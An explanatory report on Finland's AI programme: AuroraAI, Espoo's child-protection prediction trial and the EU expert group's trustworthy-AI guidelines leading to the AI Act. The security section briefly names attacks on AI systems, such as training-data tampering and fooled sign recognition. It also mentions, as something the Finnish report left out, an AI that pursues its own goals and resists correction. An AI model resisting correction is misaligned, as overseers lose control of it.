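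The evaluation relied on documents, observation, interviews and a survey of people involved in the programme. Three-quarters of respondents found AuroraAI progressive and innovative, but this does not show whether it made moving easier for any student.

Aaro Tupasela, a University of Helsinki researcher who sat on the programme's ethics board, argues in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that the planners treated AI as an almost magical solution without working out how it would function. He says one of the main consulting companies withdrew because it did not know what it was supposed to produce, and writes that AuroraAI "never managed to produce any AI-driven system".

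The plans had included a "citizen digital twin", a model of each person built from many kinds of data that could propose services before the person asked. Tupasela found no public pilot that combined different data sources in this way and that outsiders could examine. Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the ministry's list of software comes from what each side was looking for. The ministry counted a chatbot and a recommendation engine, which can work from what users type in. AuroraAI delivered tools for finding services but not the system that was supposed to model people's lives, and the legal limits on combining data were one obstacle to building it.

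The Finnish government has since turned to a narrower task, with a 2026 bill that would encourage public authorities to use automation and AI when giving advice in digital services. Authorities would have to make sure that the advice was lawful before introducing such a system, and keep checking while it was in use.

### Predicting child protection in Espoo

The city of Espoo, next to Helsinki, had already tried combining data on a large scale. In 2017–2018 it worked with the IT company Tieto on records of 520,000 people who had used its services between 2002 and 2016, covering more than 37 million contacts. The project joined records normally kept in separate systems so that analysts could follow a person, and for the first time a whole family, from one service to another. The project encrypted names, identity codes and addresses when extracting the data. The Ministry of Economic Affairs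 and Employment described these precautions in its final report but did not mention asking residents for consent, although it placed the trial in its chapter on MyData.

The project used 280 factors to predict how likely someone was to become a client of child protection services within five years. No single factor counted as a risk, but several together could. The final report calls the results "encouraging" and the trial successful but gives no error rates.

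An invented example shows why these matter. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 children will become clients within five years. A model that finds 80% of them identifies 400 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, it adds 950 false alarms. Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged children, about 30%, would become clients. A single accuracy figure would not show this, since a model that never flagged anyone would be correct for 95% of the children.

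The harm from errors depends on how the city uses the predictions. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an offer of help that parents can turn down, but serious harm if it makes a social worker suspicious of them. A missed child may wait longer for help if staff come to rely on the model. To plan budgets, the city needs only the expected number of clients in each area, and many individual errors cancel out.

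Low error rates would not be enough to show that Espoo's model helped children, because it predicts contact with child protection, not harm to a child. Families who depend on public services leave more records and meet more officials who might report a concern than families who pay for private care. A model trained on these records can learn to identify the kinds of families the city has noticed in the past. To find out whether the model helped children, Espoo would have had to offer earlier support to some of the families it flagged and compare their outcomes with those of similar families who received the usual services.

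## Trustworthy AI: the Finnish ethics group and the EU expert group

The programme's tenth key action was to steer AI in a "trust-based, human-centred direction". This covered questions such as what a city may do with predictions about which children will need protection, and who is responsible for mistakes. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment did not define the phrase in its chapter on the subject, but it wanted public bodies to be open about the systems they use, and it named discrimination and accountability as central issues. It also described understanding how AI steers people's thinking, feelings and choices as a new civic skill.

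### Why ethics was supposed to help growth

Finns' trust in one another gave Finland an advantage. In a European survey, more than four out of five Finns said they trusted their fellow citizens, the highest share in the EU. The ministry argued that clear ethical rules would build on this trust and help the economy. Companies were holding back investment because they were unsure how laws and ethical principles applied to AI. Clear rules would make the market predictable enough for them to invest, and customers would be more willing to use the results.

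A bank that wants to use machine learning to decide on loans may drop the project if it can't tell how the authorities will treat a model whose decisions its staff can't explain. Even a strict rule on explanations would remove that doubt.

This works for rules that a court or regulator enforces, but less well for voluntary principles, because a company that writes its own principles still doesn't know what the regulator will accept. The ministry asked for clear rules in each sector, but it also relied heavily on self-regulation, with industry associations promoting and supervising it.

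The nine international experts the programme interviewed doubted that AI systems had to be transparent at all. They compared neural networks to the 4G phone network, which people trust without understanding it. But a caller notices when a call drops, whereas a rejected loan applicant may never learn that the model made a mistake.

### The ethics challenge

Haataja's ethics group wanted to involve companies before there were any binding rules. In October 2018 it launched the AI ethics challenge, in which companies and other organisations committed to developing ethical principles for AI. The group published materials to help them start, and 66 organisations joined.

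A little over three months later, the organisers asked the companies what had changed. Every company that replied had started to write its own principles since joining, and many planned to apply them outside Finland as well. The ministry concluded that the challenge had affected international operations, although its only evidence was these plans.

The survey is weak evidence that companies behaved differently. The ministry did not say in its account how many of the 66 companies replied, and those that had done nothing had little reason to answer. The companies had also volunteered, so some might have written principles anyway. Above all, writing principles was what they had promised to do. To show a change in conduct, the organisers would have needed cases such as a company that withdrew a recruitment tool after finding that it treated women unfairly.

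The ethics group also recommended a national council on the ethics of technology. It would coordinate experts from different fields and promote uses of AI that made Finland more competitive while respecting human rights. One ministry would take charge of assessing AI's ethical effects.

There is no clear sign that a government set up this council. The nearest equivalent seems to be an expert group on AI and digitalisation that Sirpa Paatero, the Minister of Local Government, appointed in early 2020. Heikki Mannila, president of the Academy of Finland, chaired it. According to FCAI, the group's non-permanent members included Jaana Leikas, who chaired FCAI's ethics board. Her membership gave ethics a place in the group, but it was a general advisory group on digitalisation rather than a council responsible for ethics.

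### Three kinds of security risk

Security was the eleventh key action, and the ministry divided the risks into three categories:

- **Malicious use of AI.** Someone builds or uses a system to do harm, for example to influence how people vote.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** Someone deceives a system or tampers with its training data. Researchers had already fooled software that recognises traffic signs.
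- **Fallible AI.** The system makes mistakes without any attacker, for example because its training data was biased.

The ministry recommended improving foresight, adding AI to the national cybersecurity strategy and developing new tools for auditing AI systems. It also saw security as a market, and the actions listed included Business Finland's Digital Trust programme, which helped security companies to innovate and expand abroad.

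The security chapter considers dangers such as autonomous weapons, air crashes caused by misused drones, and failures of digital systems that could at worst bring all of society to a halt. In each case the danger comes from hostile people, malfunctions or dependence on technology. The chapter does not discuss an AI system that pursues its own goals and resists correction, although the phrase "fallible AI" could be read broadly enough to include one.

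Elsewhere in the final report, the international experts thought that AI might match or exceed human performance in most tasks in 20 to 50 years. They discussed what this would do to paid work and tax revenue, but not whether people could still control such systems. That question became a source of conflict in Ala-Pietilä's other group, in Brussels.

### How the Commission chose its experts

The European Commission invited applications in March 2018 and appointed 52 experts in June from nearly 500 applicants, according to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Their two main tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to advise on policy and investment. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).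 The members came from 28 countries, and 44% were women.

About half of the EU expert group's members represented business. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, counts 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobbying associations, against four experts in ethics. It also notes that SAP was linked to the group in three ways, through its own AI expert, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56 members, perhaps because it includes later arrivals, and also counts 26 from business. It reports that the Commission had planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies.

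Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that the selection process was undemocratic and that nobody knew the criteria. The Commission had published criteria in its call for applications, as Smuha notes, but how officials applied them is unclear. Weber's confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave up its own.

The industry also had ties to the group beyond the seats that companies held. According to EUobserver, at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding links to big technology companies. One of them, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, said that funders had no influence on his work. Even Access Now, a digital rights group that pressed for red lines, received money from technology companies.

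### The guidelines of April 2019

The experts published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. From four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) they derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight
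2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing
7. Accountability

A list of questions then helped developers check whether they met each requirement. A bank would have to ask, for instance, whether it could explain a loan decision to the applicant. After a trial with companies and other organisations, the group published a revised assessment list in July 2020.

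The guidelines' practical detail improved on most earlier codes, and even critics praised it, but companies were free to ignore it. *Laying down the law on AI*, published by Access Now, supported the guidelines' aims but called them only a first step, although Access Now's own policy manager had helped to write them.

### Metzinger and the red lines

The best-known attack came from another member, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published the same week, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best document in the world on the subject. He accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning that it cultivated ethical debate to delay regulation.

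Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. The final guidelines discuss examples like these as "critical concerns" and do not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

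EUobserver reported in 2022 that Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair, told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. In his 2019 article, Metzinger described the request more mildly, writing that a friendly Ala-Pietilä had gently asked whether the phrase could come out. He wrote that industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. He told EUobserver that the industry side had threatened to leave.

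Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, supports the main claim. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to discuss this with them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the outcome as a breakthrough by a very diverse group.

These accounts are good evidence that industry pressure changed the text, but much weaker evidence of why Ala-Pietilä made his request. He could have made it because he sided with industry or because he was trying to keep 52 people working together.

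Ethicists disagreed with each other about long-term risks, so this dispute was not one of industry against ethics. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on AI systems that might become independent of people or develop consciousness. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group cut it to a footnote stating that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Smuha confirms the split and writes that the public comments were just as divided. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger draft material that the group left out, shared his disappointment.

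Gry Hasselbalch, a member from the Danish organisation DataEthics, gave a more favourable view in *A human centric approach to AI*. She acknowledged the power struggles and criticised secrecy in ethics initiatives, but called the negotiation a success because such different interests had agreed to put people first. She also argued that guidelines could not replace laws on citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, and expected the group to return to both issues in its policy advice.

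The group did return to citizen scoring in June 2019, when it published its policy and investment advice, with 33 recommendations according to the European Commission. Among other things, the experts called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. The group had taken "red lines" out of its guidelines in April, and less than three months later it was proposing one to governments. This is the best answer to Metzinger's criticism, though it covers only part of his list.

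### Ala-Pietilä's case for binding rules

Ala-Pietilä set out his own position in *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and its Governance* (Ala-Pietilä and Smuha, 2021), written with his former coordinator. They argued that countries were treating AI as a race with fixed winners and losers, which tempted them into protectionism and could leave everyone worse off. They wanted a "level playing field", meaning common minimum rules under which companies could still compete. Some of these rules should be binding, and stricter where the risk was greater, while voluntary standards or certificates would be enough for the rest.

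This position is firmer than the guidelines he had overseen. The two authors complained that many existing requirements for AI were non-binding and too vague to hold anyone accountable. They also wrote about AI products that could travel the world "without crossing red lines".

In extracts published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger dismissed "trustworthy AI" as nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. Whether or not they had him in mind, Ala-Pietilä and Smuha answered this objection by applying the word to the whole system around a technology. Passengers board a plane because engineers have inspected it, its pilots hold licences, and someone will pay compensation if things go wrong. The aviation example is more convincing than the 4G comparison in the Finnish report because it explains what trust depends on. It also implies that AI needs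 inspectors and penalties, which the 2019 guidelines could not provide.

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha considered agreement on how to test AI systems at least as important as agreement on the requirements the systems must meet. For example, if one country requires a medical AI system to be 90% accurate and another requires 95%, neither can tell whether an imported system meets its standard unless they agree on how to test accuracy.

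On long-term risk, they came closer to Metzinger than the guidelines had. They noted that several research centres were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) or artificial consciousness. They wrote that the size of the risk called for "a common global stance and vigilance", however likely these efforts were to succeed. The passage is a footnote, so it was hardly central to their case, but it goes further than the Finnish security chapter.

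### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

| Requirement of 2019 | Form in the AI Act |
|---|---|
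| Human agency and oversight | Binding for high-risk systems, which people must be able to monitor and stop |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk systems, including accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding rules on data quality; privacy remains mostly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | Binding duties to document high-risk systems and to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
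| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding: developers must check data for bias, but diverse teams are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Mostly voluntary, through codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Binding duties to keep records and report serious incidents, with fines |

EUobserver counted only five of the seven requirements in the 2021 proposal. It quoted a Commission footnote that dismissed environmental and social wellbeing as "too vague for a legal act". The guidelines list these as a single requirement, so the quotation explains only one of the two omissions.

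The Act reflects Metzinger's red lines only in part. It bans social scoring and restricts live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. It also requires disclosure of many AI systems that would otherwise be hidden, but it does not cover military AI. It brings back the long-term risks in a limited form by requiring the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and the preamble lists problems of human control among these.

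The law also bears on the charge of ethics washing, since it shows that ethical debate did not prevent regulation, though the debate may have delayed it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the experts suspended their discussion of laws in November 2018 because they feared that the guidelines would be late. *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019) criticised the guidelines as a way of putting off effective law enforcement. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background, 2020), two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Nobody can know whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without the guidelines.

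The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules, which contain most of what came from the guidelines, were also due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Governments were still rewriting the wider package in February 2026 and, according to Agence Europe, wanted tighter limits on how suppliers of high-risk systems could use sensitive personal data.

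### How much of this was Finnish

One of the programme's aims since 2017 had been to influence the EU's plans for AI. Its documented links to the EU's work are more modest than the expert group's Finnish chair might suggest. The economic affairs ministry and the Commission jointly held a European ministerial conference on AI in October 2018. In January 2019 the programme ran a workshop in Helsinki on the draft guidelines, where the feedback was encouraging. In a footnote, Smuha lists the Finnish ethics challenge among national efforts that came before the guidelines, alongside work in Denmark, Britain and Germany.

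None of this links a particular requirement to Finland. The Commission had asked for ethics guidelines before it appointed Ala-Pietilä, and their theoretical starting point was a statement by an existing EU advisory group on ethics. The EU's influence on Finland is easier to see, since the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment called the EU draft an excellent basis for Finland's own work.

Finnish influence is clearest in what Ala-Pietilä wrote afterwards. He and Smuha praised the MyData movement for giving people more control over their data, and proposed linking the world's AI initiatives through a "network of networks", which is what the Finnish programme called its own way of working.
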